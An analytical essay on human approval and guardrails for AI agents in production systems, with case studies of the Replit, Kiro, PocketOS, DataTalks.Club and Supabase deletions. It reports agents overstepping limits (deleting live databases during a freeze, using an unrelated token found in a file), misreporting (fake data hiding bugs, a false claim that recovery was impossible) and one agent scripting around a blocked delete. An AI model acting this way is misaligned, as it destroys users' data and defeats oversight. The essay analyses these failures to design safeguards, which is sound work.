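Waiting for approval does harm even when only one change needs it. According to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. At 11:00, cell B fails 120 requests a second, so waiting five minutes for someone to approve a drain means 5 × 60 × 120 = 36,000 failed requests, even though software could have recognised the drain as safe.

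Carlesso and Medrano Llamas argued in January 2026 that a person should authorise every production change, because a command that is safe in one system state may be harmful in another. For example, rolling a program back to its earlier version is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. Gemini CLI, the command-line agent they describe, chooses from a fixed set of mitigations and can't proceed until an engineer confirms. A separate policy check can forbid an action in the current circumstances, such as a global restart during peak traffic, or require two people to approve it.

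They defended this rule only for the present and expected it to change as agents and safety systems improved. Devineni's *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint* dates the white paper to 28 May, four months later. By then, AI Operator was already acting without approval in minor incidents.

The simulated outage in their article shows that an approval may add little. The agent proposed restarting a program, and the engineer approved the plan because he thought it looked sound. The restart failed, with no reported harm. The agent then noticed that the other programs in the same cell were healthy and eventually traced the problem to an error in a recent configuration change. The engineer had approved a useless action because he was relying on the same incomplete diagnosis as the agent.

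Software is also better than a person at some of the checks. It can instantly compare the load with the remaining capacity, which an engineer woken at 03:00 may forget to do. An engineer is more useful when the data lacks an important fact, such as another team's plan to move its customers into the region soon. Human approval is therefore most valuable for changes with a large blast radius or irreversible effects. For a small, reversible action with a reliable precondition check, waiting for approval may well do more harm than the occasional mistake. Software has to enforce whichever rule an operator chooses, as the 2025 incidents at Replit and Amazon showed.

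Autonomy also affects engineers' skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, and want engineers to design the limits and evaluate the agents instead. Yet Actus sends engineers the riskiest requests, and they may have to handle everything after someone presses the Red Button. Engineers who no longer deal with routine incidents would be out of practice when they faced the worst ones. Malesevic and Heiser require every agent to have a well-defined automatic or manual backup, and a manual backup will work only if people rehearse it.

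### Rolling back past newer changes

A faster stream of changes also makes rollback riskier. Suppose the shop releases five changes a day and discovers a fault one day after introducing it. Returning to the last good version removes the faulty change and the five released since. If the shop releases twenty changes a day and still takes a day to notice the fault, the rollback removes twenty later changes.

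Some of those may be changes that the shop can't safely lose, such as a security fix or a change that allows the program to read a new format in which the database has already stored today's orders. If each later change has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one of these, the probability that a rollback removes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent for five changes, and 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent for twenty.

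Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the pull requests programmers use to submit changes. An agent that treats returning to the last good version as its safest action will therefore be wrong more often as development speeds up.

One alternative is a feature flag, a setting that turns off part of a program without replacing the program. If a new discount calculation is causing the errors, an operator can turn off that calculation and keep the twenty later changes. This works only if the developers created a flag for the calculation and the program still runs properly with the calculation turned off.

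The other alternative is to fix forward, which means releasing a small correction on top of the newest version. Google wants AI to write and deploy such corrections. In Carlesso and Medrano Llamas's simulated outage, the agent similarly wrote a change that removed the bad configuration and added a safeguard, and an engineer had to approve it before release. Fixing forward preserves the later work, but the correction is new code written under pressure and may contain another fault.

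The correction should therefore be rolled out in stages, but this makes users wait longer for it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual observation periods to become a bottleneck and want to shorten them with more sensitive automatic tests. Better tests can find errors sooner, but not those that appear only at the daily peak.

### Approval in Azure and AWS

Microsoft and AWS both sell agents that respond to incidents in customers' systems, but they handle approval differently. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes for Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents. It also recommends that teams observe the agent for two to four weeks before letting it act autonomously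 in the cases they consistently approve.

Contrary to this advice, an incident response plan, which determines how the agent handles a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode. The agent itself defaults to Review, but that setting applies only where a plan has none of its own. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft had said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit approval. A customer who remembers that description could create a plan and accidentally allow autonomous changes in production.

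Azure's agent can also take many more actions than Google's filtered catalogue allows. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool. In Autonomous mode, its permissions are therefore the main limit, and if it lacks one, it asks a user for temporary access. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

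AWS DevOps Agent has been able to change customers' resources since 25 August 2026. This ability is off by default. AWS's *What's new* calls the changes directed actions because an operator must explicitly request them. Each change also needs approval just before the agent executes it, and CloudTrail records who approved it. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the process. The role that AWS created for the agent permitted almost everything except managing identities, credentials and accounts, but this was only an upper limit. After each approval, AWS issues temporary credentials for the approved operation and resources if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains.

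In Takayama's first test, the agent planned to restore a missing firewall rule, but AWS blocked the change because the operation wasn't on the list. In the second, the agent proposed adding a missing network route. Takayama approved it, AWS added the route, and the application recovered.

AWS DevOps Agent refuses to delete resources such as servers, storage areas and database tables, even if its role permits the deletion and an operator approves it. The operator has to delete them with their own credentials. For these deletions, where a mistake is hardest to repair, AWS therefore follows the rule that a person should make every change. The rule may not carry over to AWS Ops Agent, the successor that AWS introduced in December, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

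## Replit and Amazon, 2025: when approval was not enforced

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite written instructions to change nothing. In December, a different coding agent, used by Amazon engineers, reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the live system it was supposed to fix. Both agents had credentials that allowed the deletion, and according to the published accounts, no software outside the model required a second person to review it first.

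### Nine days with Replit's agent

Replit's agent writes and runs software that customers describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours using it to build an app for SaaStr's members. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, his eighth day on the project, when Lemkin complained that the agent kept using fake data and reports to hide bugs.

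By the end of that day, the agent had deleted the app's production database, according to a post Lemkin wrote on 18 July. He had declared a freeze, and his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to the agent's messages in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, it ran `npm run db:push` without asking. A command with this name usually changes a database's tables to match a description in the app's code, so it may delete a table that the code no longer describes, along with its data. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

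The command reached live data because the app used a single database for both testing and production, which nobody at SaaStr had expected. The same command would have been routine on a test copy.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. Many news reports repeated this, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A language model generates an account of its earlier actions the same way it generates any other text, so the motive it gives may be plausible but unrelated to what produced the command. Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

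### Eleven warnings in capital letters

SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent to leave the code alone. These were instructions to the agent, with no guardrail to enforce them. Replit's software ran the model's commands over a database connection with write access, and nothing checked the commands against the freeze before they ran.

Repeating the warning may have made a violation less likely at any one step, but the risk accumulates over a long session. Even if the warnings made the agent respect the freeze at 99.9 per cent of steps, the probability of at least one unauthorised change in 500 steps would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

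To enforce a freeze, software has to remove the agent's ability to write to the database. It could switch the agent to a read-only connection and keep the other credentials where the agent can't reach them. With that in place, the database would have rejected db:push with a permission error. The agent also couldn't fix an urgent bug until a person lifted the freeze, but a freeze is meant to block changes, and the delay does little harm if freezes are short.

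Lemkin had wanted to keep discussing the app with the agent during the freeze, and Masad promised a planning-only mode for this purpose. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Whether it does depends on how Replit builds it. If the software withholds every tool that can change something, the mode is a guardrail for as long as the user stays in it. If the software only tells the model to plan and not act, the mode just adds another warning to the eleven already given.

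### The agent's false statement about recovery

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. Both statements were false. Lemkin reported the same day that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say whether every record was restored.

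The Stack found the correct answer already published in Replit's introductory documentation, which said that a rollback also reverses database changes. Neon, which then supplied Replit's databases, had explained how this worked. Neon kept a history of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could use that history to open a copy of the database as it stood at an earlier checkpoint. With this form of point-in-time recovery, dropping the tables removed them only from the current version.

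Masad explained that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documents. Without them, it was reasonable to guess that recovery was "impossible", since on many databases a dropped table is gone unless somebody made a backup. But whether data can be recovered depends on facts such as how long the provider keeps the history. An agent cannot work these out from the damaged database or its training, so a person or program has to look them up.

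The false answer could have made the loss permanent. If Lemkin had believed it and spent the next ten days re-entering records by hand, the history from before the deletion might have expired around 24 July. He told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements.

The opposite mistake, trusting a backup that doesn't exist, is more dangerous because it comes before the damage. Suppose an agent at the online shop asks to drop a table of old orders, and an engineer approves because the agent says last night's snapshot contains a copy. If the snapshot job has been failing for three weeks, there is no such snapshot, and nobody checked. The program that handles the request should query the control plane for the latest snapshot and its age, and refuse the deletion if there isn't a recent one. The shop also has to restore a snapshot now and then to know its backups work.

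After an unexpected deletion, it is better for an operator to stop the agent, save the logs and the conversation, and ask the provider which restore points exist before anyone tries a repair. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback discards the conversation with the agent as well as the later changes, so using it immediately could remove evidence of how the deletion happened. Where the service allows it, restoring into a separate database is safer because the operator can compare the copy with what is left before replacing anything.

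Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation. This should prevent the mistake Lemkin encountered. It helps less with the general problem, because documentation describes which backups the service normally keeps, while an operator needs to know which ones exist for a specific database at a given moment.

### Separate databases at Replit

Masad announced the changes on 20 July, three days after the deletion. Besides the planning mode and the documentation search, Replit would separate development from production databases automatically and improve its rollback. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta feature that became the default for new apps.

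This enforced separation would have saved Lemkin's data. Replit says the agent can now edit the development database but cannot modify the production one. It reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. An agent that ignored a freeze today could still wreck the development database, but the owner can restore it and the code from a checkpoint.

Professional developers have long kept test and live data apart. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations should apply the governance they already know instead of relying on AI guardrails alone. Separate databases do slow people down, because a new column no longer goes live as soon as the agent adds it, and the owner has to publish the change. Replit flags anything that could remove data, lets the owner test the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. It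 may also have to stop the app briefly to apply the change.

A mistake made in development can still reach live data, but only through the owner's approval. Suppose the agent renames the shop's "email" column to "contact_email" in the development database. Replit can't distinguish this from deleting one column and adding another, so it asks the owner which it was. If the owner fails to confirm the rename, publishing drops the old column with every customer's address in it. The software enforces this step, but a customer who uses Replit because they don't know databases may not understand the question.

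Some customers disliked the extra work. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one customer accepts the reasons for separating the databases but finds it annoying during heavy development and asks for the old way back. Another suggests pointing the published app at the development database, which would recreate Lemkin's setup.

The separation also depends on keeping the production password away from the agent, and Replit warns customers not to paste it into a chat. Some old shared databases remained until Replit shut them down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. Under that older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same data.

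### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Kiro is Amazon's own coding agent, which it sells to customers and also uses internally. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. Its information came from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which adds that AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never published it. Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error and not AI. The two accounts overlap more than the argument between them suggests:

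| | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours in mid-December | "Brief", with no figure |
| Service | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Action | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not mentioned in the statement |
| Permissions | The agent had those of an operator | A misconfigured role |
| Approval | Engineers let the agent work without intervention; peer review wasn't mandatory | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; peer review is now mandatory for production access |
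| Second incident | Yes, also involving an AI tool | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* places the interruption in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon says that no computing, storage or database service failed and that no customer asked about the interruption. That is believable even though it lasted 13 hours, because customers can usually wait a day to check their spending.

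Amazon's position on the second incident shifted. On 20 February a spokesperson told Sherwood News about "these brief events", in the plural, and The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second one hadn't affected a customer-facing service. In its public statement, Amazon then called the claim of a second event false. These accounts can be reconciled if something went wrong only inside the company, but Amazon hasn't published enough to confirm that.

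An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a program runs in. Deleting and recreating one is a common way to repair a test system, because scripts can rebuild it in a known state and the downtime doesn't matter. In production, users have no service until the new environment works. An agent that learned this repair on test systems, where it succeeds, could well use it in production, although nobody outside Amazon knows whether that happened here.

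### Permissions inherited from an engineer

An engineer who signs in to AWS gets credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. A coding agent running in the engineer's session sends requests with the same credentials, so the control plane cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the engineer's.

Two mistakes seem to have combined at Amazon. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The agent received all of them. The extra permissions may have gone unnoticed for months, because an engineer who doesn't intend to delete anything never discovers that they could. An agent looking for any way to finish its task is more likely to find out.

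An operator can avoid passing the excess on by giving the agent only the permissions that appear on two lists:

agent's permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ permissions for this task

The symbol ∩ means "in both". If the engineer may read, restart, reconfigure and delete, but the task needs only reading and restarting, the agent may only read and restart. A mistake in the engineer's role then does no harm as long as the task list is right. Engineers also can't use the agent to do anything they aren't allowed to do themselves. But somebody has to write a list for each kind of task, and a list that is too short stops the agent halfway through a repair. People who run into this often enough will be tempted to put everything on the list.

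Kiro's own confirmation prompt was the other approval that might have applied. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks before acting by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Public accounts don't establish whether the engineers had changed this setting or approved a plan without seeing its danger. Either way, the person who wanted the repair finished could also waive the check.

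### Access settings or the agent's choice

Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and says that any developer tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have caused the same one. If that is right, the remedy is to correct the role and review which people and agents have access to production, and special rules for AI would add little.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times put more weight on the decision to let an agent resolve the problem alone. One of them called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". If they are right, correcting one role isn't enough, because the agent will run under another role with overly broad permissions. Amazon would also need to keep destructive operations out of the agent's catalogue, give the agent its own identity, and test how often it chooses deletion when a less destructive repair is available.

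Both descriptions of the event can be true, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose it from the actions the role allowed. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent chose. Its further claim, that AI was involved only by coincidence, is harder to accept, because it requires agents to make destructive choices no more often than engineers with the same permissions would. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but the company gave no figures. If agents use engineers' credentials, the control plane's records may not distinguish their actions from the engineers' own.

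Even if agents made mistakes at the same rate as engineers, more changes would mean more incidents. Suppose engineers make 2,000 production changes a month and one in 10,000 is a destructive mistake. The company would have one such mistake every five months on average. If agents added 8,000 changes a month at the same error rate, it would have one every month. Amazon had an internal target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, according to Sherwood News.

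The argument resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website suffered several outages, one lasting six hours according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon again said that only one incident had involved AI and that the cause lay elsewhere. The document is some evidence that Amazon staff saw a pattern, but it doesn't show how often changes made without AI failed over the same period.

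### Refusing to delete what customers are using

Amazon's main published safeguard is mandatory peer review for production access, but the wording does not specify what the colleague reviews. If the colleague approves an engineer's request to enter production and repair Cost Explorer, the engineer can still hand the job to an agent, which may choose to delete the environment. The review would have stopped the December deletion only if the colleague had seen the delete command or noticed that the role's permissions were too broad.

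A more direct safeguard is to have the control plane reject any request to delete a production environment unless a second person has approved that deletion. This would have worked under either interpretation of the incident, because it applies equally to engineers and agents and doesn't depend on who configured the role.

Requiring a colleague's approval for every deletion slows routine work, because people often delete things in production, for example to replace a faulty server or clear away an old version. Suppose a team does this 20 times a week, and each time it waits 15 minutes for a colleague, who spends three minutes on the review. The team then spends five hours a week waiting and one hour reviewing, mostly for routine requests.

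The rule could instead cover only environments that still receive customers' requests. If 18 of the 20 deletions involve resources that nobody is using, the waiting falls to half an hour a week. To rebuild a live environment, an agent would have to create the new one first, move customers over and then delete the old one, much like a blue/green database deployment. The company would pay for both environments in the meantime. The rule would also miss a server that runs one job each night and receives no requests at noon, so the team would have to list such servers by hand.

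## PocketOS and two other deletions, 2026: wrong targets and deleted backups

A rule against deleting live environments works only if the software enforcing it can identify which environment is live. Between February and July 2026, three coding agents destroyed production data with commands that would have done little harm in a test environment. In two cases, the same command also deleted the backups the owners relied on, and they recovered their data only because the hosting company still had a copy.

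### PocketOS: nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its database ran on Railway, a company that hosts customers' programs and data. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the live database.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a code editor, with its built-in agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. It looked for an API token (a credential for programs) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used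 it to send Railway's control plane a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

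### Conflicting reports on the task and the recovery

Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of only in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. Both can be right, because the task concerned staging but the token the agent found also worked on production. Crane also says he never asked the agent to delete anything, and Railway's Abdelwahab agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

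Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs writes that the last three months of records were permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover them. Both match Crane's first post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes that post and says the data was restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data".

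The reports of permanent loss are therefore probably out of date. It is less certain that Railway recovered every record, because neither Crane's post nor Railway's statement includes a count. PocketOS had also been running on the old backup over the weekend. Somebody had to combine the bookings made since then with the recovered ones, and Railway didn't explain how in its statement.

It isn't clear whether the backups were destroyed. Abdelwahab writes that the request only made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane couldn't see the backups that weekend, so he couldn't restore them.

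### The "confession" and the command

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, described in headlines as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the agent generated it afterwards, as the Replit agent did with its claim that it had panicked. Still, a guess about staging would fit the task.

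One of the rules in the agent's message can be compared with its instructions, and Crane says the wording matches. The rule forbade destructive commands in git, the software that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It applied to deleting a disk only by analogy.

The command itself is better evidence, because it identified the volume by an ID, a string of letters and digits that contained neither "staging" nor "production". An engineer who saw the command before it ran might have approved it too. Software could have caught the error if Railway had required the environment's name along with the ID. An agent working on staging would have sent "staging", and Railway would have found that the ID belonged to production and refused the command.

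### A token for domains that could delete a disk

A token's scope is the set of resources and operations that it permits. Crane complains that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it permitted everything. Abdelwahab says that customers could choose a token that covered a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and could narrow a project token to a single environment. Users could also grant specific permissions to another company's app. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token page didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work needed.

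PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but this one was for managing domains, which a company mostly needs to do in production, where its customers are. The project and environment scopes that Abdelwahab lists restrict which resources a token can reach, while Crane also complained about which operations it can perform. A token that can change production's domains and has no limit on operations can also delete production's disk.

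Railway has since changed its API, the interface for requests from programs, to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer wants them back. The dashboard already did this, but the API used to delete volumes at once. Railway now delays deleting the backups too, and it plans to make clearer how much access each token gives.

Railway wants agents to connect through its server for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software. The server offers agents a fixed set of tools. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly and are never stored in a file. An agent can still pick the wrong project from the ones it may reach, or find an old token with wider access in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue goes too far. Customers have to find and revoke these old tokens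 themselves.

Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Text-message approval is stronger, because an agent can look up the name and type it but can't answer a message on Crane's phone. Typing the name could still help, since the agent might learn from it that the volume belongs to production.

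### Grigorev and the state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine-learning engineering. On 26 February 2026 he lost the platform that held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. He describes the loss in his alexeyondata newsletter, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

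Grigorev managed his AWS infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes resources to match configuration files, which list what should exist, such as one network and one database. A separate state file records which real resource each entry refers to, for example that "course database" is a particular database in his AWS account. The `plan` command lists the changes needed to make the real resources match the configuration, and `apply` makes them. The `destroy` command deletes the resources recorded in the state file.

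Terraform doesn't search the account for a database that looks like the one in the configuration. If the state file has no record of it, Terraform plans to create it. The effect of a command therefore depends on which state file is in the folder:

| State file in the folder | `apply` | `destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Creates a second copy of everything | Deletes nothing |
| Records only the duplicates | Completes the duplicates | Deletes the duplicates |
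| Records production | Changes only what differs from the configuration | Deletes production |

That evening Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. He put it in the course platform's Terraform project so that the two could share a network, which would save $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

He had recently changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without that record of existing infrastructure, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so Terraform was already creating the resources by the time he asked about the number.

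Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, using AWS's own command-line tool. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old laptop. He didn't notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the one that recorded production. When some duplicates were awkward to delete one at a time, the agent suggested `terraform destroy`. This seemed sensible to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. Terraform deleted the production database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

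Fortune attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `destroy` would have deleted nothing if the state file had still been empty. The agent's suggestion would have been a good one a few minutes earlier, but the correct state file arrived halfway through the cleanup, so Grigorev lost the platform.

Terraform can list everything that `destroy` would delete and wait for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation. The list would have included the course database, and Grigorev, who knows Terraform well enough to teach it, would probably have recognised the database there.

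### A snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see

At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS made a snapshot every night at 02:00. Then he found that the snapshots were gone too, because the deletion request had covered everything. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, and got a reply in 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that didn't appear in his account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One of the recovered tables had 1,943,200 rows.

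If this was the 02:00 snapshot, it lacked everything students had submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Grigorev describes the database as fully restored and doesn't mention any missing submissions.

He then moved the state file to S3, AWS's file storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, gave the new website its own Terraform project, and began making backups that Terraform doesn't manage. The agent can prepare a plan, but Grigorev now reads it and runs all Terraform commands himself.

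He kept one AWS account for everything. He told Rootly that separate accounts for development and production would have made the accident technically impossible, but that he considers them too much work for one person. That is a reasonable choice for a course platform with good backups, but it depends heavily on his own attention, and he says his remaining problem is overconfidence in his Terraform skills.

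### Supabase: a production address in the shadow database's field

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase. The Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

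The website used Prisma, a tool that programs use to read and change a database. Prisma stores each change to the database's structure, such as a new table, in a file of commands called a migration. To work out what structure the migrations should produce together, Prisma runs them all in order in a second database, called the shadow database, and inspects the result. Prisma wipes the shadow database before every run, because a command to create a "users" table would fail if the table already existed.

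Usually Prisma creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Many hosting companies don't allow this, so the developer has to create one by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns against giving the main database's address instead, since that might delete all the data.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` on 28 July with the production database's address set as the shadow database's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The losses Antipov lists include users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of migrations, so the tables for blog posts and API keys were missing. A few minutes later the agent stopped and reported the damage. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from partial backups and other sources.

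The `diff` command is as safe as a dry run when it has the right address. Prisma already had a guardrail for agents. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes how the tool detects popular coding agents and requires explicit confirmation before `migrate reset`, which is meant to empty the database. In this case, `diff` did the wipe to prepare for a comparison, so the confirmation for `migrate reset` didn't apply.

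At least three Railway customers had made the same mistake since May, and none mentions an agent. bushmasterhtps (2026), in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, lost about nine months of work records. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had no backup schedule, and the only backup, made after the wipe, was empty. yousefnijim (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, had up-to-date migrations, so Prisma rebuilt all 37 tables correctly but without any rows, and a health check that looked only for the right tables would have passed.

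### How far Prisma's redesign would help

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such losses are failures of the tools, not the agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes the tool, and the article promotes its new version, Prisma 8, but the technical changes are specific enough to assess. Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two versions of the recorded structure without connecting to any database, so there is no database address to enter incorrectly.

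Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version. Each migration specifies the version it starts from and will not run on any other. Madden lists a wrong connection address among the mistakes this prevents, but the check catches that mistake only if the intended and actual databases are at different versions. Many teams deliberately keep staging and production at the same version, so a migration meant for staging would also pass the check on production.

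Madden acknowledges that if an agent has the password to the production database, no tool can prevent it from connecting directly and running whatever it likes. To address this, Prisma plans to offer a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs the password.

### Where the safeguards failed

The agents made similar mistakes, but different safeguards were missing:

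| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | A staging volume, if the agent's later message is right | Duplicate resources | A disposable shadow database |
| What misidentified it | An ID that didn't show the environment | A state file that changed during the cleanup | The production address in the wrong field |
| Access | A token for domains that covered the whole account | AWS access to both websites | Production access that the developer had granted |
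| Deletion protection | A 48-hour delay, but only in the dashboard | None that stopped the command | None for this command |
| Ordinary backups | Unavailable after the deletion, apart from one three months old | Deleted with the database | Partial |
| Recovery | About three days, from a copy at Railway | About 24 hours, from a copy at AWS | Partly from backups, partly by rebuilding |

Narrower access would have prevented all three losses, even if the agents were wrong about their targets. The PocketOS agent did not need access to production. Claude Code only needed to create a few resources for a new website, and the Supabase agent could have worked on a copy. Restricting access would have taken the most work in Grigorev's case, because the two websites shared a network.

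When an agent needs to delete things, software can require proof that the target is disposable. For example, a tool could write a mark into each shadow database when a developer sets it up, and refuse to wipe any database without the mark. A production database wouldn't have the mark, so an address that pointed to it by mistake would produce an error. This is safer than keeping a list of production databases to protect, because if somebody forgot to record a database, the tool would refuse to wipe it. Comparing the shadow and production addresses wouldn't be enough, since one database can have several addresses.

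Deletion protection, a setting that makes the control plane refuse to delete a resource, would have stopped Terraform from deleting Grigorev's database. He points out that anyone with sufficient access can switch it off. A person who hits the refusal will probably stop to think, but an agent may try to get around it, particularly if the error message explains how. Madden quotes a warning that ends by naming the option that ignores data loss. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a post about a coding agent that wrote a Python program to do the same thing as a delete command that had been blocked. The story is second-hand, but an operator can easily guard against such workarounds by giving the agent credentials that can't change the protection setting.

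### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the control plane takes a resource out of service at once but keeps its data for a set period, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. PocketOS would have benefited most, because Crane noticed the loss quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He could have had the volume back that afternoon instead of three days later.

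The deletion delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay has expired. A week would cover weekends and most holidays, though the owner pays for the extra storage. The owner sometimes has a good reason to delete data immediately, for example when a customer demands it, and a separate operation can do that with a permission that agents don't have.

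Grigorev would have needed the delay to cover his snapshots as well as the database. AWS's hidden copy had much the same effect, but he hadn't known it existed and had to wait a day for it.

Delayed deletion wouldn't have saved the Supabase project. Prisma emptied the tables through an ordinary database connection, so the control plane never received a request to delete anything. Railway had introduced the delay for all volume deletions by the time the three Railway customers wrote their posts, but it didn't help them because their volumes still existed. For this kind of loss, the owner needs point-in-time recovery or a separate backup.

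### Backups that don't share the fate of the data

The specification for resizing a database requires a snapshot that the agent can't delete. Grigorev's snapshots were intact and recent, but the request that deleted his database removed them too.

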